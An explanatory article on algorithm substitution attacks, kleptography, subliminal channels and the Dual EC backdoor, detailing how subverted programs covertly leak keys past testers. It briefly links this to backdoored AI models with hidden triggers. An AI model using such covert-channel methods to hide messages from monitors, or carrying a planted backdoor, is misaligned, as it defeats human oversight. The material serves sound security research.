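# Algorithm substitution attacks and subversion-resilient cryptography, and what their defences offer for backdoored AI models

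## Background: secrets leaked by the program that should protect them

An algorithm substitution attack (ASA) replaces a correct implementation of a cryptographic algorithm with a subverted one that looks normal to its users but serves whoever planted it. In the standard example, a program encrypts messages and the recipients can read them as usual, but the encrypted messages also leak the sender's secret key to an eavesdropper who knows where to look. Much of the literature calls the party behind the swap "big brother"; a more neutral word is subverter. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) gave the attack its present name, using the example of a web browser whose encryption code an intelligence agency has replaced with its own.

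Ordinary security proofs give no protection here because they assume the attacker does not know the key, but a subverted encryption program must have the key to encrypt. Research on the problem began in cryptography and has since spread to AI models in which someone may have planted hidden behaviour.

### Keys, signatures and tests

Encryption turns a readable message into a ciphertext, which should look like noise to anyone who lacks the key. In symmetric encryption, the sender and the receiver share one secret key, a string of random bits. Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt.

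If a program always turned the same message into the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper could see when the sender repeated a message. Many schemes avoid this by mixing in a fresh value, the initial vector (IV), which is sent unencrypted with the ciphertext. The specification, which defines exactly what an honest implementation should compute, may require the IV to be 128 random bits. Bellare and colleagues point out that someone with black-box access, who sees only the program's inputs and outputs, can never confirm that the bits were random. The IV is therefore a good place for a subverted program to hide a stolen key.

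A digital signature shows where a message came from. The signer uses a secret signing key to compute a short string from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the string is valid for the message, and nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a new valid string.

A pseudorandom function is a function with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can recompute every output, but the outputs look random to everyone else. A subverter can therefore use one to disguise a leak so that only someone with the key can recognise it.

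"Looks like coin flips" has an exact meaning, which Carnemolla and Di Raimondo (2024), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks on Symmetric Encryption*, set out as a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin. On heads the referee answers the tester's queries with the pseudorandom function, and on tails with truly random values. The tester then guesses which way the coin fell, and the tester's advantage is

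advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1.

A tester that guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, one that is right three times in four has 0.5, and one that is always right has 1. The function counts as pseudorandom if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if it eventually drops below one divided by any polynomial in that parameter.

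The same game applies to any two things a tester might try to tell apart, including an honest program and a subverted one. The two are indistinguishable if no efficient tester can tell them apart. An ASA is undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish the subverted program from the honest one without the subversion key, a secret that the subverter holds. This guarantee covers only the access that the game gives the tester. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo note that the usual definitions leave out a user who takes apart the program's binary code, times its execution or counts its requests for random numbers.

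### Subliminal channels

The idea that a valid-looking output can carry a hidden message came out of arms control. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, recounts its origin in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998). In 1978, the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Under the plan, as outlined in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos, and a Soviet sensor package in each silo would report a single signed bit showing whether a missile was there. The sensor had to send nothing more, because ten extra bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, and a Soviet Union that knew which silos were full could have aimed a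 first strike at them.

Simmons found that the signatures themselves had room for extra bits. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, in *The Newton Channel*, explain how this works in the ElGamal signature scheme. The public values are a prime p and a base g, and the signer's secret key is x. To sign a message M, the signer picks a fresh random number k and publishes two values:

r = g^k mod p, and s = (M − xr)/k mod (p − 1).

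Nobody who checks the signature can see how the signer chose k. To send ten covert bits, a signer can try different values of k until the last ten bits of r match them, which takes about a thousand tries. Each further bit doubles the number of tries. An accomplice who also knows x can receive a much longer message, because they can solve the second equation for k, and k itself can hold the message. The signature is valid in either case, and according to Anderson and colleagues, nobody can detect the hidden message in any given signature, even in principle.

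Simmons called this a subliminal channel. He illustrated it with two prisoners whose warden agrees to carry their letters only if he can read them. The prisoners hide their escape plan in the letters' authentication data. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons also wrote that a system with n bits of authentication can carry some number of covert bits, fewer than n, but loses one bit of protection against forgery for each covert bit. By 1998 he reported that the most popular signature schemes had room for perhaps a couple of hundred covert bits per signature, while the first channels had held only a couple.

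The missile story should be treated with some caution, although the mathematics of the channel does not depend on it. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited* (2018), which retells the story, includes a reader's objection that the SALT II treaty, which usually features in it, did not require any reduction in Minuteman missiles. According to the same account, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, accepted the flaw in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

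### Kleptography

Simmons's prisoners leak information deliberately, whereas Adam Young and Moti Yung considered a device that leaks its owner's secrets without the owner's knowledge. Yeh's survey of the field, *SoK* (2025), dates their proposal to 1996, and the name "kleptography" appears in the title of *Kleptography: Using Cryptography Against Cryptography* (Young and Yung, 1997). The attacker is the manufacturer of a sealed cryptographic device, who builds its own public key into the device. The device uses that key to hide the user's secrets in its normal output, and only the manufacturer, with the matching private key, can read them. An engineer who opens the device finds the public key and learns that something is wrong, but still cannot read the leak. In a simpler design, by contrast, the subverted code contains a symmetric subversion key, which anyone who takes the code apart can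 extract and use.

Bellare and colleagues wrote in 2014 that some cryptographers seemed to have dismissed kleptography as far-fetched. They gave no reasons, but one was probably that the attack needs someone who can slip altered code or hardware into products used by millions of people, and there was little public evidence that anyone had done so. The US government had sought access to encrypted traffic openly, through the Clipper Chip, a design that would have guaranteed the NSA the key, and had backed down by 1996. There were warnings, though. In 2003 Eu-Jin Goh, Dan Boneh and two colleagues wrote that a government could persuade large software vendors to ship web encryption with hidden key recovery, and that users would not notice.

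### Dual EC and the Snowden documents

In September 2013, newspapers began reporting on NSA documents about encryption that Edward Snowden, a former agency contractor, had leaked. A random-number generator, Dual EC, drew the most attention. Such generators supply the keys, the IVs and the k in each signature, so anyone who can predict the generator's output can predict those too. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, recall that the algorithm had long looked suspicious because it was much slower than the alternatives and its output was less random.

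Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working back from the product to the number is infeasible. The generator keeps a secret state s. In each round it outputs most bits of the x-coordinate of the point sQ, then takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next state. Whoever chose the points may know a number d for which P = dQ. That person can reconstruct sQ from one round of output by trying all values of the few missing bits, then multiply it by d to get sP. The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, from which they can compute every later output.

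Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two researchers at Microsoft, announced this in 2007. According to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, on a website where cryptographers have collected the evidence about Dual EC, the attacker needs 32 bytes of output. Some such d always exists. The argument over Dual EC is about whether anybody knows it, which the published points do not show.

The origin of the points is fairly well documented, although Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) found no named author for the algorithm in any of the three standards that include it (from ISO in 2005, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2006, and ANSI). John Kelsey, one of the NIST document's two official authors, stated in slides from December 2013 that P and Q came "ultimately from designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA". Ball, Borger and colleagues reported in *The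 NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* that the agency was spending more than $250 million a year on a programme to make commercial products "exploitable", and that one goal in its 2013 budget request was to influence standards for public-key technology. They also quoted a memo about the drafting of one international standard: "Eventually, N.S.A. became the sole editor."

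It is an inference that the NSA's designers knew d and kept it in order to eavesdrop. Ball and colleagues wrote that the memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness. They did not name Dual EC, but their description fits it: a standard that NIST adopted in 2006, with a flaw that two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. Later coverage in the *New York Times* used the name. A post on Lawfare, a site on national security law, soon warned that the *Times* account might have been overstated. The blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* quotes a defender of the agency who dismissed talk of NSA-linked weaknesses in algorithms as "just innuendo". In the same post, a member of a standards committee that had helped to remove the algorithm replied that everyone on the committee thought the weakening was deliberate. The inference is strong, since the agency had the motive and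 supplied the points, but nobody has published d.

According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the basic attack is a highly oversimplified picture of how the back door would work against TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Products were exploitable to different degrees because they exposed different amounts of the generator's output and some had bugs in their versions of Dual EC.

NIST warned implementers not to use its own algorithm, as the blog post *RSA warns developers not to use RSA products* (2013) recounts, and reopened the standard to public comment. The disclosures also changed which threats researchers considered realistic. Yeh treats the work on ASAs that began in 2014 as a second, post-Snowden branch of kleptography. In the paper that founded this branch, Bellare and colleagues said that ASAs might well be in use, possibly on a massive scale, but that they had no empirical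 evidence of it.

### Subverted code and subverted standards

Dual EC revived the study of ASAs, although it was not itself an ASA. *Public-Algorithm Substitution Attacks* (Bellare, Riepel and Shea, 2025) distinguishes ASAs from maliciously designed algorithms or parameters. In an ASA, the code departs from a sound specification. When an algorithm or parameter is maliciously designed, the weakness is in the specification itself, so the code can follow it exactly and be open for anyone to inspect. Testers who compare a program with its specification might therefore catch a substitution, but a faithful implementation of Dual EC would pass the same test.

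The Snowden documents bear on both kinds. Ball and colleagues reported that, besides its work on standards, the agency altered companies' software or hardware and found ways into commercial encryption chips, sometimes with the chipmakers' help. A source told the *New York Times* that in one case an American manufacturer agreed to put a back door into new computer hardware before shipping it to a foreign intelligence target.

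A recent case of substituted code is the backdoor in xz, a data-compression package included in most Linux systems, which came to light on 29 March 2024. Hidden code in new releases interfered with the way servers check remote logins, but it did not leak a key. Bellare, Riepel and Shea describe how the attacker would instead present a certificate containing a signature and some data of the attacker's choosing, which would make the server follow a different code path while validating the certificate. An input that makes a subverted program depart from its normal behaviour is called a trigger. The package was open source. Ten years earlier, Bellare and colleagues had doubted that open source is the safeguard many people take it to be, because cryptographic libraries are very complex and few experts review them. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo add that users often install ready-made binaries, which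 someone can tamper with after the source code has passed review.

A backdoor in an AI model is also hidden behaviour that someone has planted. The model performs normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves on inputs that contain a trigger. The comparison with ASAs has a technical basis, because Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues used a digital signature scheme to plant an undetectable backdoor in a machine-learning model, and Bellare, Riepel and Shea extended that construction to subvert cryptographic functions.

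## How a subverted encryption program leaks its key

A subverter wants the program to leak information without users noticing. These goals conflict. A program that simply attached the user's key to every message, encrypted under the subversion key, would give the subverter the whole key. But the recipients' software could no longer decrypt the messages normally, and someone would investigate. In their 2014 paper, Bellare and colleagues defined a measure for each goal and showed that, for most randomized symmetric encryption schemes, a subverter can recover the whole key while black-box tests have practically no chance of detecting the subversion.

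### Detection and surveillance

An honest encryption program takes the user's key K and a message, and returns a ciphertext. The subverted program takes the same inputs plus a subversion key S, which the subverter has built into the code. It also takes a public label for the user, such as an IP address, because a real program would have that information and a subverter could use it. The program may keep state, which is information it stores between encryptions, such as a counter. Once the program is in place, the subverter only has to collect ciphertexts from the network and use S to work out K or the messages.

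Every subversion in the model must meet the decryptability condition: the ordinary decryption program, using K alone, correctly decrypts whatever the subverted program encrypts. A subverter needs at least this to stay hidden. *Substitution Attacks against Message Authentication* (Armour and Poettering, 2019) recounts that Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering thought the condition too strict. They objected that decryption sometimes fails for innocent reasons, so a program whose ciphertexts fail to decrypt with probability 2^-128 should also count as undetectable. The objection does not affect the attacks below, because they do not need decryption to fail. It matters for defences, because a defence that assumes perfect decryptability may miss a program that breaks the condition very rarely.

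Detection is a game of the same type as the one for pseudorandom functions:

1. The referee picks a random subversion key and secretly tosses a coin.
2. The tester asks for the keys of as many users as they like, and submits messages of their choice for encryption under those keys.
3. On heads, the referee encrypts with the honest program. On tails, the referee uses the subverted program.
4. The tester guesses which way the coin fell.

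The detection advantage is again twice the probability of a correct guess, minus 1. The tester represents all users, who know their own keys but not S. Bellare and colleagues point out that a large advantage would not mean that real users could catch the subversion, since they probably would not know what to look for. A small advantage rules out every test that relies on inputs and outputs, which leaves users with the much harder job of reverse-engineering the code.

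The game has many users but one subverter, so a tester can detect some subversions by comparing users' outputs. For example, a subverted program might send the same secret random string as every user's first IV. A tester with only one user's key would see a string that looks random, but a tester with two users' keys would see the same string twice and detect the subversion.

In the surveillance game, the player is now the subverter, who receives S but none of the users' keys. The subverter also chooses messages, receives ciphertexts from either the honest or the subverted program, and guesses which program made them. Bellare and colleagues call a scheme secure against surveillance only if the subverter does little better than chance for every subversion that meets the decryptability condition. This standard requires far more than keeping messages unreadable, because a subverter who cannot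 tell whether their program is running cannot use it to read messages either.

The subverter wants a detection advantage close to 0 and a surveillance advantage close to 1. Recovering K is enough for the second, because the subverter can then check whether the recovered key decrypts the ciphertexts. Testers and subverters see the same kind of ciphertexts in the two games, so their advantages differ only because they hold different secrets.

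### Replacing the initial vector

The easiest schemes to subvert are those whose IV anyone can read from the ciphertext. They include two common ways of encrypting long messages, cipher block chaining with a random IV and counter mode with a random starting point.

The attack uses a block cipher, a keyed function that scrambles blocks of a fixed length. Anyone with the key can run it backwards, but to everyone else its output looks random. Suppose that the IV and the user's key are both 128 bits long. When the subverted program encrypts its first message, it sets

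IV = E(S, K),

where E is the block cipher. For every later message it picks a random IV, as an honest program would. A subverter who intercepts the first ciphertext reads the IV, runs the block cipher backwards with S, and has K. One ciphertext is enough to decrypt that message and everything else the user encrypts under the same key. The idea builds on the 2003 work of Goh, Boneh and their colleagues, who suggested that a server could send an encryption of the session key in place of a random value that the protocol calls for.

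A tester who knows K still cannot compute E(S, K), so the IV looks like any other random string. Bellare and colleagues prove that a tester who asks for the keys of q users has a detection advantage of at most

q²/2^128 + (advantage against the block cipher).

The q² term accounts for the chance that two users have the same key, which would make their first IVs match. For a million users, it is about 2^-88. The other term is negligible if the block cipher is secure.

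The attack depends on the program keeping a record of what it has sent. E(S, K) is the same every time, so the program can use it only once and needs a counter to record whether it has. If the machine restarts and the counter resets to zero, the next message carries the same IV as the first. Honest random 128-bit IVs practically never repeat, so an observer who compares the two has evidence of subversion, although they might blame a faulty random-number generator. The design is also awkward for the subverter, who has to intercept one particular ciphertext.

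A stateless version avoids both problems by leaking one key bit at a time. For each message, the program picks a random position ℓ in the key and sets

IV = E(S, K[ℓ] ‖ ℓ ‖ R),

where K[ℓ] is the key bit at that position, R is a string of fresh random bits, and ‖ joins strings together. With a 128-bit key, the key bit takes up 1 bit of the block and its position 7, which leaves 120 for R. The subverter decrypts each IV and fills in the bit it contains. Since R changes every time, the IVs do not repeat and the program has nothing to remember. A restart gives nothing away as long as the machine still supplies fresh random bits afterwards.

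The subverter pays for this with a longer wait. The positions come up at random, so many of the later ciphertexts leak bits that the subverter already has. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after someone who gets a random coupon with each purchase and wants the full set. Bellare and colleagues estimate that a key of k bits takes around k ln k ciphertexts, which for 128 bits is 128 × 4.85, or 621. This is slightly too low as an average. After 621 ciphertexts, about one of the 128 positions will typically still be missing. The exact expected number, from the formula that Armour and Poettering give, is

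k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k),

or about 695 for a 128-bit key.

The stateless version is almost as hard to detect as the original. The bound on a tester's advantage is now q²/2^120 plus the block-cipher term, where q is the number of encryptions the tester examines. For a billion encryptions, the first term is about 2^-60.

### Biasing the ciphertext

The biased-ciphertext attack of Bellare and colleagues also works on schemes that encrypt the IV or otherwise hide it. It needs only some randomness in the encryption, so that the same message under the same key can produce many different ciphertexts, depending on the random bits, or "coins", that the program draws.

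The program has a pseudorandom function F, with S as its key, that returns a single bit for any ciphertext. In effect, F gives every possible ciphertext a label of 0 or 1, and nobody can see the labels without S. To leak bit number j of the user's key, the program outputs only a ciphertext C whose label equals that bit:

F(S, C) = K[j].

About half of the possible coins lead to a suitable ciphertext, so the program can encrypt the message, check the label, and try again with new coins until the label is right. This takes two tries on average. An honest program could have produced any of these ciphertexts, so they all decrypt normally. The subverter computes the label of each ciphertext it intercepts, which reveals the key one bit at a time. A 128-bit key takes 128 ciphertexts, whatever the messages contain.

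In the full construction, F also takes the message's number and the user's public label as input, so every encryption gets a fresh set of labels, even if the user sends the same message twice.

The attack fails if none of the available coins gives the right label. With r bits of randomness there are d = 2^r possible coins. Each has the wrong label with probability 1/2, so the chance that all of them do is 2^-d. The probability of failing on any bit of a k-bit key is then at most

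k × 2^-d.

With 7 bits of randomness, d is 128. For a 128-bit key, the bound is 128 × 2^-128 = 2^-121, or about 4 in 10^37. The bound falls so fast because d is an exponent in it, and d doubles with each additional random bit. With 3 random bits the bound would be one half, and with 4 it would be 1 in 512. Real schemes typically use between 96 and 128 random bits, so in practice a lack of randomness does not make the attack fail.

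### Why knowing the user's key does not help

A tester in the detection game may know the key, the message and even which key bit the program is leaking. If that bit is 1, the tester knows that a subverted program would output only ciphertexts labelled 1, but cannot tell which ciphertexts those are, because the labels look random to anyone without S. The subverted program chooses at random from what looks like a random half of the ciphertexts, and to the tester this looks almost exactly like choosing at random from all of them.

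The "almost" comes from the rare case in which no ciphertext fits. It is easiest to see with only two possible ciphertexts, A and B. There are four equally likely ways to label them: both fit, only A fits, only B fits, or neither does. The program outputs A half the time in the first case and always in the second, so A appears with probability

1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/8.

With two possible ciphertexts, A and B, the subverted program outputs each with probability 3/8, whereas an honest program would output each with probability 1/2. The remaining 1/4 is the probability that neither ciphertext leaks the right bit. For d possible ciphertexts, Bellare and colleagues prove that each appears with probability (1 − 2^-d)/d instead of the honest 1/d. Summed over all d ciphertexts, the difference is 2^-d, the probability that none of them leaks the right bit.

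From this they derive a limit on detection. A tester who asks for q encryptions has an advantage of at most

q/2^d + (advantage against F).

With d = 128 and a trillion encryptions, the first term is about 2^-88. Anyone who did noticeably better could tell F from a random function, which would break the pseudorandom function.

The proof's only assumption about the scheme is that different coins lead to different ciphertexts, a property Bellare and colleagues call coin injectivity, or at least that every ciphertext comes from the same number of coins. Schemes that reveal or encrypt their IV meet this assumption.

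The subverter, however, sees that all 128 labels in the same traffic match the corresponding bits of the key. With an honest program, the probability of this happening by chance would be 2^-128.

### Doing without stored state

The biased-ciphertext attack of 2014 still keeps a counter, because the program needs to know which key bit comes next. Bellare, Jaeger and Kane (2015), in *Mass-surveillance without the State*, removed it. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2017), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective*, explain the method as part of a proof that such attacks are a form of steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking ones. The keyed function now returns a position as well as a bit:

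F(S, C) = (j, b).

The program draws new random coins until F maps the resulting ciphertext to a position j and a bit b that matches the key bit at j. The program no longer chooses which bit to leak, because the ciphertext determines the position. The subverter can apply F to any ciphertext to learn a key bit and its position.

Random positions bring back the coupon collector's problem, so the subverter needs roughly 700 ciphertexts instead of 128. The program also has to give up at some point if it keeps drawing unsuitable coins, and it then sends a ciphertext that leaks a wrong bit. Hodges and Stebila (2021), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks*, cite an example from the 2015 paper with at most 13 tries per message and 896 ciphertexts, for which the chance of recovering a 128-bit key is close to one half. That figure looks cautious. The formula that Hodges and Stebila use for a closely related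 attack multiplies the probability that no ciphertext carries a wrong bit by a lower bound on the probability that every position has come up:

(1 − 2^-13)^896 × (1 − 128 × (127/128)^896) ≈ 0.79.

In return, the subverter gets an attack that works on more schemes. According to Armour and Poettering, it applies to all randomised encryption schemes, whereas the 2014 version needed coin injectivity. The ciphertexts must have enough min-entropy, a measure of unpredictability that depends on the most likely output. If the most likely ciphertext has probability 2^-η, the min-entropy is η bits.

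The subverter can also start listening at any time, because without a counter the order of the ciphertexts doesn't matter. Restarting the machine doesn't disrupt the leak either. If the program used a counter, the subverter would have to know the number of each ciphertext, and a machine that restarted after every hundred messages would never leak the last 28 bits of a 128-bit key.

Bellare, Jaeger and Kane also adopted a stricter definition, strong undetectability, in which the tester sees whatever the program has stored. An honest program for a stateless scheme stores nothing, so even a small counter would reveal a subverted one. They justified the stricter definition partly by arguing that resetting the state, through "a reboot or cloning to create a virtual machine", exposes the 2014 attack. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and its owner can copy it while it is running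 and run the copy from the same point.

Resets clearly expose the first IV attack, because the IV repeats. For the biased-ciphertext attack, the 2015 argument overstated the risk of exposure. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway had written in 2014 that a reset would help an observer, but apparently not enough to detect the attack if the scheme drew its coins from a large enough space. Suppose a tester repeatedly resets the program and encrypts the same message under the same key. Each reset restores the counter, so the labels stay the same and the program chooses from the same half of the ciphertexts. If only 128 ciphertexts are possible, a tester who does this several hundred times will see about 64 of them and never the others, which is a clear sign of subversion. If 2^128 are possible, hardly any ciphertext comes up twice, so nobody can notice that half of them are missing.

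Hodges and Stebila confirmed this with a proof. In their version of the detection game, the tester can return the program to any earlier state as often as they like. They show that the biased-ciphertext attack remains undetectable, with an advantage of at most

2 × (advantage against F) + n²s²/2^(η+1),

where n is the number of encryptions, s is the maximum number of tries for each, and η is the min-entropy of the encryption. With 128 bits of min-entropy, 13 tries and a billion encryptions, the last term is below 2^-61. With 7 bits it is greater than 1 from the second encryption on, so it guarantees nothing. Seven bits of randomness are therefore enough to hide the attack only from a tester who cannot reset the program.

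Several later attacks were much easier to detect in the same game. Joonsang Baek and colleagues designed one that leaks the signing key of the Digital Signature Algorithm through only three signatures, and proved it undetectable by a tester who can reset the program to its initial state. Hodges and Stebila detected it by resetting the program to an intermediate state instead. They asked for two signatures, returned the program to its state after the first, and asked for another signature on the same message. The last two signatures were identical, which would almost never happen with an honest program. Attacks by other researchers on signatures and key exchange failed in a similar way. Stored state can expose a subverted program when it completely determines the next output. The biased-ciphertext attack avoids this because it uses fresh randomness every time.

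### The danger of choice

All of these attacks depend on a choice that the specification leaves to the program and that nobody outside can check. Bellare and colleagues call this "the danger of choice". Random coins are one example. Another is variable-length padding, where a subverted program can leak the key through the amount of padding it adds. Bellare and colleagues note that protocols often allow such choices for vendors' convenience or as a political compromise.

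"Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance" concludes that encryption should be deterministic and stateful, with both sides tracking something like a message counter. If the recipient will accept only one ciphertext for each message, a subverted program whose output must still decrypt correctly can't leak the key through its choice of ciphertext.

Bellare and colleagues' advice to use deterministic encryption goes against a long tradition. In 1984, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali explained that deterministic public-key encryption is dangerous because an eavesdropper can see when a message repeats, and can test a guess by encrypting it and comparing the result. Bellare and colleagues reply that state can remove these threats without randomness. With a counter, for example, the same message gives a different ciphertext each time. They expect other benefits too, since deterministic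 software is easier to test and needs no new random bits once it has a key. Their advice fits a reliable connection between two parties who share a key, but it applies less clearly where the two sides cannot easily keep their state synchronized.

A scheme that is perfectly secure in the surveillance game can still leak through channels that the game does not record, most obviously timing. A subverted program could produce exactly the ciphertexts that an honest program would, and reveal the key through tiny delays between them. Bellare and colleagues leave such channels out of their model, but say that one might have enough capacity to leak a session key.

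Timing can also expose a subverted program. A program that biases its ciphertexts often has to encrypt a message more than once, and a tester who knows the normal speed may notice the delay. Hodges and Stebila write that timing tests would easily detect one of their own attacks, a variant of the 2015 one, even if it were limited to two tries per message. They leave open whether any attack can withstand both resets and timing tests. The IV attacks should be harder to catch this way, since they add only one block-cipher operation to an encryption.

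Deterministic encryption does not stop leaks from other parts of a protocol. Two computers that set up a secure connection usually exchange random values before they encrypt anything, and Bellare and colleagues warn that a subverter could use those values to leak the upcoming session key or the internal state of a backdoored random-number generator. The model also does not cover an adversary who both subverts the program and steals keys from the user's machine by other means. *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration* (Colombo and Vizár, 2025) notes that earlier work had dealt with each threat alone, and studies attackers who coordinate the two.

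## How far the attack reaches and how much it can leak

The biased-ciphertext attack needs only a program that can produce many valid outputs for the same input, and a lot of software besides encryption can do this. Berndt and Liśkiewicz worked out how far the idea extends by proving that ASAs and steganography are two forms of the same problem. This let them apply existing results from steganography, including a limit on how much a general-purpose attack can leak at a time.

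### Subversion as steganography

In the theory of steganography that Berndt and Liśkiewicz use, an encoder hides a message in the documents it sends to a decoder while a warden watches. The ordinary traffic forms a channel, which assigns a probability to each possible next document, given everything sent so far. The encoder can draw sample documents from the channel and shares a secret key with the decoder. The system is reliable if the decoder almost always recovers the message, and secure if no efficient warden can tell the encoder's documents from ordinary ones.

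An encryption scheme forms a steganographic channel, whose documents are the ciphertexts that an honest program might produce. Berndt and Liśkiewicz prove that a scheme has an undetectable and reliable ASA exactly when its channel has a secure and reliable system for hiding messages. The subverted program corresponds to the encoder, the subverter to the decoder, and the tester to the warden. The encoder and decoder share the subversion key as their secret.

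They prove each direction by building one attack out of the other. Given a steganographic system, the subverted program runs that system's encoder. Whenever the encoder needs a sample document, the program encrypts the user's message with fresh coins and supplies the ciphertext. It then sends the ciphertext the encoder selects. A tester who could detect this program could also detect the steganography as a warden, so if the steganographic system is secure, the ASA is undetectable.

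In the other direction, the encoder uses an ASA that needs ℓ ciphertexts to leak the hidden message. The encoder first generates an honest key and ℓ honest random messages, then encrypts those messages with the subverted program. Only the ciphertexts, which are the last ℓ of the 2ℓ + 1 documents, carry hidden information.

This channel is unusual because its first document is the user's key, which the warden sees. A real eavesdropper would not see it. The proof needs this because the tester in the detection game knows the users' keys, so the matching warden must know them too. Algorithm substitution attacks are therefore equivalent to a demanding kind of steganography, in which the hidden message must go undetected by a warden who can decrypt everything.

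### Which algorithms a subverter can use

The same construction works if any other randomised algorithm with a built-in secret takes the place of the encryption program. Berndt and Liśkiewicz give one general attack for all of them. To leak a secret of m bits, it needs at most about m² outputs, and a tester's advantage is at most, up to constant factors,

m⁴/2^η + m²/e^s + (advantage against the pseudorandom function),

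where η is the min-entropy of the output and s is the maximum number of tries for each output. For a 128-bit secret, m⁴ is 2^28. With 128 bits of min-entropy the first term is about 2^-100, but with 28 bits or fewer the bound guarantees nothing. The second term shrinks quickly as the program allows itself more tries.

Any algorithm whose output has enough min-entropy is therefore vulnerable to an undetectable ASA. This includes randomised signature schemes, for which Ateniese, Magri and Venturi had proved a similar result in 2015.

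A deterministic algorithm has a min-entropy of 0, so its channel contains only one possible document at each step and has no room for a message. Berndt and Liśkiewicz conclude that a tester can always detect an ASA on such an algorithm by running an honest copy on the same inputs and comparing the results. However, their definition counts an ASA as successful only if it leaks reliably no matter which inputs the user supplies. A program that behaves honestly except on a rare trigger does not meet that condition, so the theorem does not rule it out.

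### The price of each hidden bit

The biased-ciphertext attack must give each ciphertext a secret label of b bits, instead of one bit, to hide b bits in it. A random ciphertext has the right label with probability 2^-b, so the search takes 2^b tries on average. The table shows the effect on a program that encrypts a message in one microsecond and keeps track of which part of a 128-bit key it has already sent.

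| Bits hidden per ciphertext | Average tries | Time per ciphertext | Ciphertexts for the whole key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 microseconds | 128 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.26 milliseconds | 16 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 66 milliseconds | 8 |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes | 4 |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years | 1 |

A user would barely notice a leak of eight bits per ciphertext, but leaking 32 would make the program unusable. The total number of encryptions needed to leak the key also grows, from 256 at one bit per ciphertext to more than 17 billion at 32.

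An efficient program can make only a polynomial number of tries, say κ^c, where κ is the security parameter and c is a constant. The 2^b tries needed to hide b bits must fit within κ^c, so b is at most c × log₂ κ, which is a limit "on the order of log κ". For κ = 128, a program that makes κ² = 16,384 tries can hide 14 bits.

Nenad Dedić and colleagues proved such a limit for steganography in 2009, and Berndt and Liśkiewicz extended it to ASAs that are both universal and consistent. A universal attack works on every encryption scheme. It can run the honest encryption program on keys, messages and coins, but has no information about the program's internals. A consistent attack sends only ciphertexts that the honest program produced. The 2014 and 2015 attacks on encryption meet both conditions, as do the attacks on signatures by Ateniese and colleagues.

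An attack of this kind that makes n trial encryptions can leak b hidden bits in a single ciphertext with probability at most about n/2^b. The proof assumes a random oracle, an idealised hash function whose outputs are truly random. Berndt and Liśkiewicz say that a longer version of their paper needs neither this assumption nor the consistency condition.

The limit applies to each ciphertext separately, so it slows a subverter down without stopping them. *On the Gold Standard for Security of Universal Steganography* (2018) points out that universal steganography needs a huge number of samples to hide long messages, but that this matters much less for short ones, such as a cryptographic key. Berndt and Liśkiewicz also note that the stateless attack, which leaks one bit at a random position each time, wastes much of the available capacity. If it leaked blocks of 7 bits instead, a 128-bit key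 would fill 19 blocks, and the subverter would need about 67 ciphertexts on average, compared with about 695 for the one-bit version. The program would then need an average of 128 tries per ciphertext.

### Attacks built for one scheme

The attack that replaces the initial vector leaks a whole 128-bit key in one ciphertext after a single try, which seems to break the limit. In counter mode the program's random coins appear unchanged at the start of the ciphertext, so the program can set them directly without searching.

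Berndt and Liśkiewicz had to deal with this case in their proof because a program can carry out the counter-mode attack with only black-box access to the encryption. It can detect that the coins it puts in come out again. They therefore modified counter mode so that the coins pass through a hash function before they reach the ciphertext. A program can still choose its coins, but it cannot predict the hashed values, so it has to go back to searching. Since a universal attack must work on this scheme too, the limit holds for universal attacks in general. The limit does not protect a scheme whose structure lets a program compute the coins that produce the output it wants.

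The amount of randomness in the output still limits how much a tailored attack can leak. Berndt and Liśkiewicz point out that a scheme using 10 random bits can reliably carry at most 10 hidden bits in a ciphertext. Counter mode with a 128-bit initial vector can carry 128, and the attack on the initial vector uses all of them.

Some newer schemes can hide far more than the couple of hundred bits that Simmons estimated for the popular schemes of 1998. One is ML-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST has standardised among its replacements for public-key algorithms that a large quantum computer could break. Idrassi (2026), in *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding*, calculated that a subverted signer could hide 2,272, 3,168 or 4,448 bytes in one ML-DSA signature, depending on which of the three approved parameter sets it uses. Even the smallest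 of these is enough for 142 keys of 128 bits.

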